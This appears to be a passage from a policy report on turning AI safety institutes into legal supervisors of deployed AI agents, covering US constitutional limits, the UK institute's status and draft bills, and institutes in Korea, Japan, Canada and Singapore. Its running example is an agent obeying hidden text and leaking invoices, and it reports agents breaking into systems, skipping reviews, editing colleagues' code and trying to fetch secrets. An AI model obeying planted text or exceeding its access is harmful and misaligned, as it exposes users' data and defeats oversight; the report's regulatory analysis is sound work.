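Suppose the imagined statute requires platforms to provide "logs" without defining them. A platform might hand over a list of the websites its agent visited but withhold the text the agent read there, including the hidden instruction that caused an invoice to leak. The center could argue that "logs" includes this text, but a judge would decide without giving the center's view any special weight. Companies in different parts of the country might get different answers until a higher court settled the matter.

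Congress can avoid much of this with definitions, but a list of record types written in 2027 may be out of date by 2029. It can instead expressly authorise the center to decide by rule which records platforms must keep. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to give an agency this kind of discretion, and courts check that the agency has stayed within its limits. Because the ruling concerns questions of law, courts still generally defer to an agency's reasonable findings of fact, such as how often an agent obeyed hidden text in tests.

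### How much Congress may delegate

A statute that leaves too much to the center could face a different objection, that Congress has handed over its own power to make law. The Supreme Court asks whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and has rarely struck down a statute for lacking one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld the fund through which telephone companies subsidise service for poor and rural customers. The statute did not cap the fund, but the majority found that it stated clearly enough what the money was for.

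The hypothetical power to order repairs of "dangerous" faults would probably pass this test, though Congress could easily make it less vulnerable to challenge. It might define a dangerous fault as one likely to cause unauthorised payments, the loss of private data or physical injury, and require the center to weigh the cost of a repair against the harm. These limits would also help a platform show that the center had exceeded its authority. Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* gives Congress a reason to include them, because he asked what the Court would do about the lawmaking powers that Congress has delegated to agencies the president now controls. He wrote only for himself, and the lenient test still applies.

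Delegating to private bodies requires more care. A private company calculated what the telephone fund needed, and the Court accepted this because the company was subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which made the decisions. Private auditors could therefore examine an agent platform and recommend repairs, as long as the center reviewed their work and issued any order itself.

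Congress could let the center adopt an industry technical standard for agent permissions after considering objections to it. A clause requiring platforms to follow whatever version the industry body later publishes would be constitutionally doubtful, because private companies could then change their competitors' legal duties.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil case that courts of law traditionally heard. A suit seeking a fine usually falls into this category because fines are meant to punish. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose fines for securities fraud through its in-house judges. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision might call into question more than 200 statutes that allow agencies to impose civil penalties.

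Two years later, the Court upheld another agency's system of fines. The FCC had found that AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile failed to protect their customers' location data, and had set penalties of $12 million to about $80 million. The companies paid, then argued that the process had denied them a jury. On 4 June 2026 the Court rejected their argument 8–1. It held that the FCC's orders did not definitively resolve what the companies owed, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc*. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented, accepted that part of the reasoning.

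The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains how the FCC imposes penalties. The FCC notifies a company of the alleged breach, considers its reply and sets a penalty. The company can pay and appeal to a court without a jury, or it can refuse to pay and do nothing. If it refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then decides the facts without deferring to the FCC. Until the government wins, the FCC cannot collect the money, charge interest or hold the unpaid penalty against the company in other proceedings. The SEC, by contrast, could take its fines directly from a person's wages or tax refund.

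The imagined center could safely copy the FCC's system. A clause letting it collect fines itself would be constitutionally doubtful. The government might argue that no jury is needed because refusing to hand over an agent's logs, unlike the securities fraud in *Jarkesy*, does not resemble any traditional lawsuit. The Court has accepted such arguments before, but in *Jarkesy* it warned against applying this exception to the jury requirement too freely.

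An AI regulator that copied the FCC's process would be slow to collect fines. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit, although litigation is expensive and some will worry about their reputation. Daily fines for continued disobedience would increase the pressure to comply, and a jury could decide how many days to count. But the Court repeated in *AT&T* that the government may not make a constitutional right too costly to exercise, so very large daily fines would invite a legal challenge.

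The center would also depend on the Justice Department, which might decline a case because it had other priorities or too few lawyers. Congress could give the center more control over which cases to bring by letting it sue on its own behalf, but after *Slaughter* the president could still dismiss a director who sued a company he favoured.

Another design would let the accused company choose between a hearing at the center and a trial in federal court. Members of Congress proposed this for agencies generally after *Jarkesy*. The Congressional Research Service thinks *AT&T* gives the proposal some support, because a company that picks the agency has arguably given up its right to a jury voluntarily. A small platform might prefer the cheaper hearing, while a large one would probably choose court.

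An order to fix a fault does not raise the same problem, because courts of equity, which sat without juries, traditionally issued orders to do something or to stop. The statute could therefore let the center ask a judge to enforce a repair order or a demand for logs within days, and a platform that defied the judge would risk contempt of court. Such quick enforcement would usually protect users better than a fine several years later.

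A court might also make the platform give up its profits from the fault. In *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided on the same day as *AT&T*, the Supreme Court treated the surrender of illegal gains as an equitable remedy. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026), the government need not show that victims lost a measurable amount of money. The remedy could therefore be useful when an agent leaks thousands of invoices and nobody can calculate the damage. It would be less useful against a platform that withholds its logs, since doing so may not have earned it any identifiable profit.

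### Demands for logs

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the leading modern case on business records, the Supreme Court struck down a city requirement that hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court did so because hotelkeepers who refused could be arrested on the spot, without first having a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand.

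The hypothetical power to demand logs is therefore constitutionally safe if the center sends a written request, limits it to relevant records and gives the platform a few days to object before a judge. The platform should have to preserve the logs in the meantime. If inspectors could arrive unannounced and penalize anyone who turned them away, the clause would probably be unconstitutional. The Court allows surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but it has been reluctant to add others, and adding platforms that sell shopping agents would be hard to justify.

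An agent's logs also contain information about its users, including their emails, purchases and travel plans. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that the government generally needed a warrant to obtain a person's past locations from a mobile phone company, even though the company owned the records. The case concerned a criminal investigation, and courts may be more lenient towards a safety regulator, but a demand for every user's conversations would still be legally doubtful. The statute could require platforms to remove names where possible, let the center see identifiable messages only when it needs them, and bar it from passing them to the police without a warrant.

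#### Disclosure and free speech

A company can also object under the First Amendment when the government compels it to speak. Courts have been fairly tolerant of duties to disclose plain facts about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that a lawyer's advertisement include factual information about fees. The Court was stricter in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), ruling against California's requirement that certain pregnancy clinics tell patients about state services, including abortion.

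Requiring a platform to give existing logs to the center in confidence is among the safer requirements, because the platform need not express an opinion or address the public. A duty to warn customers that an agent can obey hidden text would probably also survive a legal challenge if the warning were accurate and short. A duty to publish the company's views on contested risks would be more doubtful. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that these reports forced the companies to take positions on controversial subjects.

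An AI statute could avoid much of the difficulty by requiring companies to report test results, incident counts and descriptions of safeguards. If Congress also wanted companies to assess the chance of a catastrophe, it could require them to send those assessments to the center rather than publish them. A confidential reporting requirement could still face a legal challenge, but companies would not have to endorse a disputed opinion in front of their customers.

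The power to order repairs could also raise free speech objections, depending on what the center wanted to change. Whether the First Amendment protects an AI model's output, and whose speech that output would be, remains contested. The center would have little trouble defending an order that required an agent to ask its user before sending a payment, because the order would regulate a transaction. An order that required an agent to stop recommending a lawful product, or to change how it discussed an election, would be much harder to defend.

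## The UK institute's legal status and the promised frontier AI bill

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a government with a majority in the House of Commons could give the UK institute compulsory powers without most of the legal risks an American regulator would face. Labour won such a majority in July 2024, on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill to impose them. The institute also has no statute of its own, so it depends on ministers for its existence, as well as on companies for access to their models.

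### A body that ministers can move and rename

The institute is legally part of the government department that houses it. No Act created it or lists its duties, and a minister can change its name, remit or location without a vote in Parliament. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed it in February 2025 by written statement. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that its work centred on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and not on free speech or bias. He gave it a new team to study criminal misuse at the same time.

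On his first day in office in July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since 2023, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition "a big mistake".

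The reorganisation also split the people a supervisor would need across departments. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to an enlarged business department and online safety to the culture department, which also has the minister for cyber security. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, which may help the institute and the regulatory officials stay in touch.

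The institute has probably gained influence from being close to the prime minister. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. Burnham asked for the letter to be made public, and his office put it online the next day, when he was due to speak to MPs about the same risks. He could have kept it private, and might well have done so if it had criticised his own policy.

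The institute's leaders also have government roles. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. This is ordinary for a body that advises ministers but would be awkward for a supervisor, whose decisions might embarrass the taskforce.

### From a promised bill to a cabinet committee

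In September 2024 the government was drafting an AI bill with two reported aims: to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding, so that they could be enforced, and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body (a public body that ministers do not run from day to day). The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with people from industry, universities and civil society, describes the commitments 16 companies had made at a summit in Seoul that year. They had agreed to assess the risks of their models, decide what level of risk would be intolerable and describe how they would stay below it.

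According to ControlAI, the government repeated its promise about the institute in its 2025 response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Kyle did not mention the promise in his February 2025 statement on the institute's new name.

By May 2026 opposition MPs were pressing the government for its AI bill. In Commons questions published by Westminster Brief, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked Narayan where the bill was. He replied that the government had delivered 75% of its action plan, and did not mention a bill. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's tests had not stopped Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach.

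Narayan answered that many of those images were already illegal and that British regulators control AI "at the point of use". This is the government's best argument for doing without a frontier AI bill. If a travel agency's AI agent leaks customers' invoices, data protection law already applies to the agency. But the flaw may lie in a model the agency rents, and point-of-use rules give officials much less power over the company that developed it.

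The 2026 King's Speech, which set out the government's bills for the parliamentary session, evidently included no frontier AI bill, since committees were still calling for one months later. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Narayan said in August that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if necessary, but that he did not want to obsess over the mechanism. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

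The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill that month. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill, which ControlAI drafted, would ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the human authorities in charge. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and this one would do little about an ordinary AI shopping agent.

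The most detailed proposal so far is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to obtain a model, require incident reports or halt a launch. The committee valued the institute's work but found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. Developers had assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them.

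The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, with a new regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require companies to have their safety claims independently checked, pause risky training, block a launch and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks the country should accept, and the institute would supply the technical evidence.

Burnham has moved some way towards the committee's view. On 30 November he acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI improves, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He called for independent checks on developers and quick incident reports, but 10 Downing Street presented these as terms for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will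 seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. Such an agreement could include countries that British law cannot reach, but Parliament would probably still have to pass an Act before anyone could enforce it against a company in Britain.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

While the AI bill was pending, the UK government began adding AI measures to the *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, which Parliament was already considering. That bill, introduced in November 2025, updates the 2018 security rules for essential services such as water and electricity. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September 2026 that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security.

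Narayan set out the government's plans in a speech on 12 October, after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the government would explore using the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were already working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

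Nuala Polo, UK policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the hospitals and utilities that suffered them.

A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed a new power in an amendment about AI incidents, with detailed regulations and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The House of Lords added AI agents to the bill, which then went back to the Commons. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the clause would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

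People disagree about how far the clause reaches. The government's stated purpose is to find out how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish them if they refuse. On her reading, the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier simply because an energy company used its model. She also complained that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine the clause. According to Miller, when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

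Even on Smith's reading, the bill mainly concerns the security of essential services. The travel agency's leaky agent would probably fall outside it, while the same fault in an energy company's agent might bring the model's developer within it. The clause also applies only after an incident. Miller's company, HelmGuard, found that its AI agents had skipped required reviews and changed colleagues' code, and that one had tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. HelmGuard's defences stopped that attempt, so there was no incident, and the bill would not require the company to report the near miss.

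Neal Swaelens, who runs the company Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that any duty to report must come with monitoring of AI agents as they run. He gave the example of an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal, an incident that took months to come to light.

### Choosing a legal form

A government that decided to create a supervisor could choose from at least five forms. All of them would need an Act to create the powers over companies, but they differ in who could use those powers and how easily a minister could interfere.

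| Form | What Parliament would have to set up | Who would decide on a disputed order |
|---|---|---|
| Minister's powers, used by the institute's officials | Only the powers | The minister |
| Executive agency | Only the powers | The agency's chief executive, subject to the minister |
| Arm's-length public body | The powers and usually the body | The body's board |
| Non-ministerial department | The powers and usually the department | The department's board or head |
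| Existing regulator | New duties and powers | The regulator |

Giving the powers to a minister would be quickest. Civil servants can already exercise most of a minister's legal powers in the minister's name, so the institute's staff could start work without a new board or a new employer. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, a unit of the business department, already enforces product safety law from inside government. The government tabled the cyber amendment, which uses this route, a week after Narayan's speech, while the institute has waited more than two years for its statute. Parliament would still have to choose the right minister. If it gave the powers to the business secretary, the institute's officials in the Cabinet Office would be working for a different minister.

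The weakness of this arrangement would show the first time a decision became politically difficult. Suppose the institute's officials find that a popular American shopping agent is leaking its users' invoices, and they recommend an order to switch off its email function. The minister is about to conclude a trade agreement with the United States, so decides to wait. The officials cannot issue the order against the minister's wishes, and as civil servants they would be expected to keep their disagreement private. A court could overturn the minister's choice only on limited grounds, such as irrationality. A minister could also push for an order against a company that had annoyed the government, though the company could challenge it in court.

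An executive agency has its own chief executive and accounts but remains part of a department. One example is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which can take unsafe medicines off the market. Becoming an executive agency would give the institute more settled management and a clearer public identity, but the minister would remain responsible for its decisions and could still intervene in them.

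A statutory arm's-length body would have more protection. If the institute had been one in July 2026, Burnham could still have placed it under a different department, but it would have kept its board and legal duties. The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommends this form, but only for research, standards and advice, arguing that companies would trust the institute less if it could punish them. Its model is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data and is independent of the health department by statute. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, holds the enforcement powers. The paper also concludes that the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was less effective because it never became independent, as the government had intended it to.

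ControlAI would instead turn the institute into a regulator, with a board that set the thresholds for licences and could order a company to shut down a model. The House of Commons committee would leave the acceptable level of risk to ministers, who answer to Parliament. The committee has the better case on this point, because how much danger the public should tolerate is a political question that experts cannot settle by testing. But the regulator should be able to decide, without asking a minister, whether a particular company has exceeded the limit.

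A non-ministerial department would be more independent of ministers than an executive agency, because officials or a board run it and answer directly to Parliament. The Competition and Markets Authority, which investigates mergers and cartels, is one. This form would suit a supervisor that often had to make decisions unwelcome to a foreign government. But it would take time to set up, and the supervisor would still need the institute's testers or some of its own.

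Extending the duties of an existing regulator would avoid creating a new body. The Information Commissioner's Office says it has regular supervisory contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could already investigate the leaked invoices because they contain personal data. It would have much less authority over an agent that damaged a company's computers without affecting personal data. The Tony Blair Institute's paper found that many existing regulators lacked the money, powers and technical knowledge to deal with AI even in their own fields. The AI Security Institute could help several of them with testing, but each would still oversee only the part of an agent's behaviour within its remit.

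The government could also use two of these forms one after the other. The Tony Blair Institute's paper mentions giving interim powers to ministers while Parliament prepares a second bill for a permanent regulator. Ministers might grow used to the powers and never introduce the second bill. Parliament could guard against this by making the interim powers expire after perhaps three years, and by requiring a minister who rejected the AI Security Institute's advice to publish the advice and the reasons for rejecting it.

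## Legal forms in Korea, Japan, Canada and Singapore

South Korea's institute has a statutory basis, unlike Britain's, but still has no power over AI companies. The other three institutes exist by government decision. Japan's is hosted by a government-funded agency, Canada's by a ministry and Singapore's by a university. The host matters because it often employs the testers, and because some hosts are much closer than others to an official who could give a company an order.

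### Korea

The South Korean government opened its institute on 27 November 2024, about a month before the National Assembly passed the law that now covers it. It belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body that lent the institute its first staff. The first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters at the opening that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. He also wanted to keep safety rules from holding Korean companies back.

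Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 says that the Minister of Science and ICT "may establish" a safety institute, according to the paraphrase in *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (Vietnamese Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal, 2025). The institute's six tasks are to analyse risks, study policy, develop ways to evaluate safety, research safety technology and standards, cooperate with other countries, and support the safe operation of AI systems. None of these tasks involves inspecting companies or telling them what to do.

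The minister holds the compulsory powers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, Article 40 lets the minister investigate after learning of a possible breach or receiving a complaint. The power covers duties to label AI-generated content and deepfakes, and to ensure the safety of "high-performance" models and of "high-impact" systems, which are used in sensitive fields such as health care, energy and hiring. If the minister finds a breach, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. This is closer to enforcement than to supervision, because the minister needs a suspicion or a complaint before investigating.

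Article 43 caps fines at only 30 million won (about $20,300), whereas the EU can fine a model's developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: ignoring a corrective order, failing to tell users in advance that a service uses AI, and, for large foreign companies, failing to appoint a Korean representative. The representative requirement may be the most useful to a future supervisor, because it gives officials someone in Korea to send orders to. It applies to foreign companies with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won, Korean sales of at least 10 billion won or a million daily users in Korea. It covered OpenAI and Google when the Act took effect, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

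Few companies had any safety duties at first. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for high-performance AI. The government also thought no Korean service yet counted as high-impact, because it reserved that class for fully automated systems. Newer models may have crossed the high-performance threshold.

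A travel agency whose AI agent leaks its customers' invoices would probably fall outside both classes. The minister could fine the agency for not telling customers that it uses generative AI, but could not order it to repair the agent under the Act's safety duties. The Personal Information Protection Commission, Korea's data protection authority, could deal with the leak under privacy law. DLA Piper concludes that Korea has no single supervisory authority for AI, since the commission and the communications and competition regulators retain authority over their own fields.

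The government also promised companies a grace period of at least a year. The Korea Herald reported that the government would neither investigate nor penalise anyone during it. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that it would still investigate exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage. Either way, the minister has made little use of these powers so far, and the government may extend the grace period beyond January 2027.

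The same minister is responsible for helping the Korean AI industry grow. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Data centres cost far more than testing, so the gap exaggerates the difference in the ministry's priorities. But a minister who plans to spend so much on the industry's success may hesitate to order a leading company to suspend a product.

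#### A statute, and then an agreement with OpenAI

On 17 June 2026, five months after the Act took effect, the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on the safety of the most advanced models and of AI in high-risk fields (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*). Article 12 gave the institute a legal purpose but no right to see OpenAI's models, so it needed the company's consent, as the British and American institutes do. A legislature can therefore recognise an institute in law without giving it power over companies.

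The institute's dealings with other companies also look like help rather than oversight. In February 2026 it held a security workshop with two American research organisations, RAND and MITRE, where a MITRE engineer described how a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant change where a payment goes. ZDNet Korea's *[현장] "AI 보안이 혁신이자 안보"…AI안전연구소, 미국 랜드·마이터와 전략 공조* reports that companies could then sign up for individual advice on their own AI systems, though this advice was presumably not binding.

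*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a paper by the American think tank ITIF, proposed amending Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems already in use, monitor failures and publish its findings. This would make it harder for a minister to object if the institute tested a popular product. But the institute would also need the right to demand a company's logs, and permission to test does not include that right.

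Members of the National Assembly have proposed going further. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, the journalist 안 (2026) counted nine bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August to amend the Act. One, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 colleagues, would make companies limit an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Unlike the present Act, that bill could apply directly to the travel agency's agent. Another, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety.

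The government has since chosen a route that suits such bills. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, with separate legislation for defence and security (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ten days later, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported criticism that the Act leaves unclear which companies have which duties. The critics also thought it offered too little help in deciding who is responsible, and in compensating victims, when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm.

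### Japan

Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-funded body. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) assigned it to examine how to evaluate AI safety (*Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024). METI and the Digital Agency jointly oversee IPA, but neither controls the institute's policy alone. According to slides by the institute's director (Murakami, 2024), a council of ministries in the Cabinet Office considers the institute's important business, and a steering committee inside the institute reports to the council.

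By August 2025, 12 ministries and agencies were taking part, including the police and the health and agriculture ministries (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). This arrangement helps spread test results across the government. A health official, for example, could use them to question a medical device maker under laws the health ministry already enforces. The arrangement is less suitable for a supervisor, which sometimes has to act within hours. If the institute found that a shopping agent was leaking invoices, several ministries might take an interest without any having a clear duty to stop it.

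Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed by Parliament in 2025, has no chapter on the AI safety institute, which therefore still depends on government decisions. It has no chapter on penalties either. The Act's 28 articles, published in Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), cover principles, government measures, a national plan and an AI strategy headquarters. Their stated purpose is to promote AI research and use in a planned way.

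Article 7 is the Act's main provision on companies that use AI in their business. They must cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act, and should try to use AI to work more efficiently. Under Article 16, the government studies cases where misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice.

The duty to cooperate gives Japanese officials slightly more leverage than British ones. If a company refuses to answer questions about its agent, Japanese officials can tell it that it is neglecting a legal duty. But the Act provides no fine for refusing and no way to force an answer. Large Japanese companies often follow official guidance anyway, because they expect to deal with the same ministry for years. A foreign developer with no other business before that ministry would have less reason to do so.

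### Canada

Canada placed its institute inside a ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, in November 2024. A small office there handles policy and relations with other countries, while other bodies carry out the research. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, describes two research streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together leading scientists, manages projects that researchers propose, while the National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, works on projects that the government chooses.

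The arrangement lets a small office draw on many scientists, but the department could not simply send CIFAR's researchers to examine a company's agent. The National Research Council could do this more easily, since the government sets its projects, but it would still need the company's permission to look at anything ordinary customers cannot see.

The department (ISED) says the institute's goal is to "advance the science of AI safety" so that governments can understand the risks and act on them. Its biggest project with Britain fits that goal. In July 2025 the two countries' institutes and CIFAR agreed to fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The Government of Canada (2025) presented the partnership as a way to make the next generation of systems more reliable.

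When Canada's institute opened, ministers still expected an AI law to accompany it. Manufacturing Automation's *Canada introduces the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute to address AI risks* lists the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of the same strategy, along with a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The bill would have let the industry minister order audits of AI companies and appoint a commissioner within the department to help enforce the law. It lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued.

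If the bill had passed, the institute's policy staff and the commissioner would have worked for the same minister, and a worrying test result could have led to an audit. Without a general AI statute, the minister can ask a developer to repair a dangerous agent but has no AI law to invoke if the developer refuses. Privacy, consumer and criminal law still apply and may well cover the leaked invoices, but they give nobody a general right to examine how a company tests its agents before anything goes wrong.

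### Singapore and Australia

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. It works on testing, safer model design and ways to tell where digital content comes from, and gives the government scientific advice. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state agency that regulates telecommunications and media, had helped fund the centre since 2022.

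Singapore was able to designate a university centre quickly, which gave the government a working research team from the start. But a university would be an awkward supervisor, because its researchers expect to publish their work and often collaborate with technology companies. A developer forced to hand over its logs could reasonably ask who else in the laboratory would see them, and whether any of those people had a project with a competitor. If Singapore wanted to supervise AI agents, it would probably do better to give the powers to the media authority, which already regulates companies, and have the centre do the testing under contract.

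Australia announced an institute in November 2025 and put it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, a form close to Canada's. The Australian and Canadian industry departments also have a memorandum of understanding on AI safety, according to ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

### Which institute would be easiest to convert

The table shows each institute's legal form and who, if anyone, has the five things a supervisor needs. It leaves out powers under privacy law and other general legislation.

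| | Korea | Japan | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | State research institute | Government-funded agency | Industry department | University |
| Legal basis | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Government decision | Government decision | Government designation |
| Perimeter | Set by the Act, for the minister | Companies have a general duty to cooperate | None | None |
| Information powers | Minister, after a suspicion or complaint | None that anyone can enforce | None | None |
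| Continuing judgement of firms | Institute, only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
| Power to require correction | Minister | Guidance and advice only | None | None |
| Sanctions | Minister, up to 30 million won | None | None | None |

Korea's institute would be the easiest to convert because the country already has a law with duties, investigations, orders and fines, though the institute's own legal form helps less. Canada's office would be simpler to reorganise than Korea's institute, since its officials already work for a minister. But the Canadian Parliament would first have to legislate the duties and powers, and it did not finish its last attempt. Japan would have to add enforceable duties to its Act and choose one of the 12 ministries and agencies to make decisions.

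The Korean minister could start by having the institute do the technical part of investigations under Article 40. That might not need a new law, because the list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) includes one on delegating authority and entrusting tasks to others. The institute's testers could reproduce a fault and tell the minister whether the company's explanation was plausible, but the minister would still sign any order.

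Real supervision would require amending the Act. The minister would need the power to demand information without a suspicion or a complaint, and to impose fines large enough to matter to a large developer. The Act would also need a duty that covers ordinary agents, such as the limits on permissions in Kim Hyun's bill. If the National Assembly wanted the institute to issue orders itself, it should probably move the institute out of ETRI, which develops technology for the Korean companies that the institute would supervise.

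## From testing models to monitoring deployed agents

An institute with new legal powers would still have to learn how to supervise agents in use. Its staff now test models, mostly one at a time and under conditions they control. They would also have to monitor the agent ecosystem by collecting data on which agents run where, which models and tools those agents share, how they affect one another, and which failures recur.

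| | Model evaluation | Ecosystem monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One model or agent, and tasks that the testers choose | Records from many companies about their agents, tools and incidents |
| Method | Repeat the tasks in a laboratory and score the results | Combine the records, look for patterns and investigate the worrying ones |
| Output | An estimate of what the model can do or how well its safeguards hold | An account of what is going wrong, how widely, and which companies can fix it |

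Before a shopping agent goes on sale, evaluators can measure how often hidden text makes it forward its user's invoices, and they can change one condition at a time to find out why. Monitoring could show officials how many other agents run on the same model, which of them can send files, and whether any users' invoices have already leaked. But officials cannot replay past events with a different model, and they see only the failures that somebody recorded.

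### What 300 clean tests leave open

Suppose testers try the hidden text on the agent 300 times and it never forwards an invoice. If its true failure rate were 1%, its chance of passing 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the testers can rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, but not lower ones. If people use the agent a million times a day in similar conditions, a rate near 1% would mean about 10,000 failures a day. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests cannot show that.

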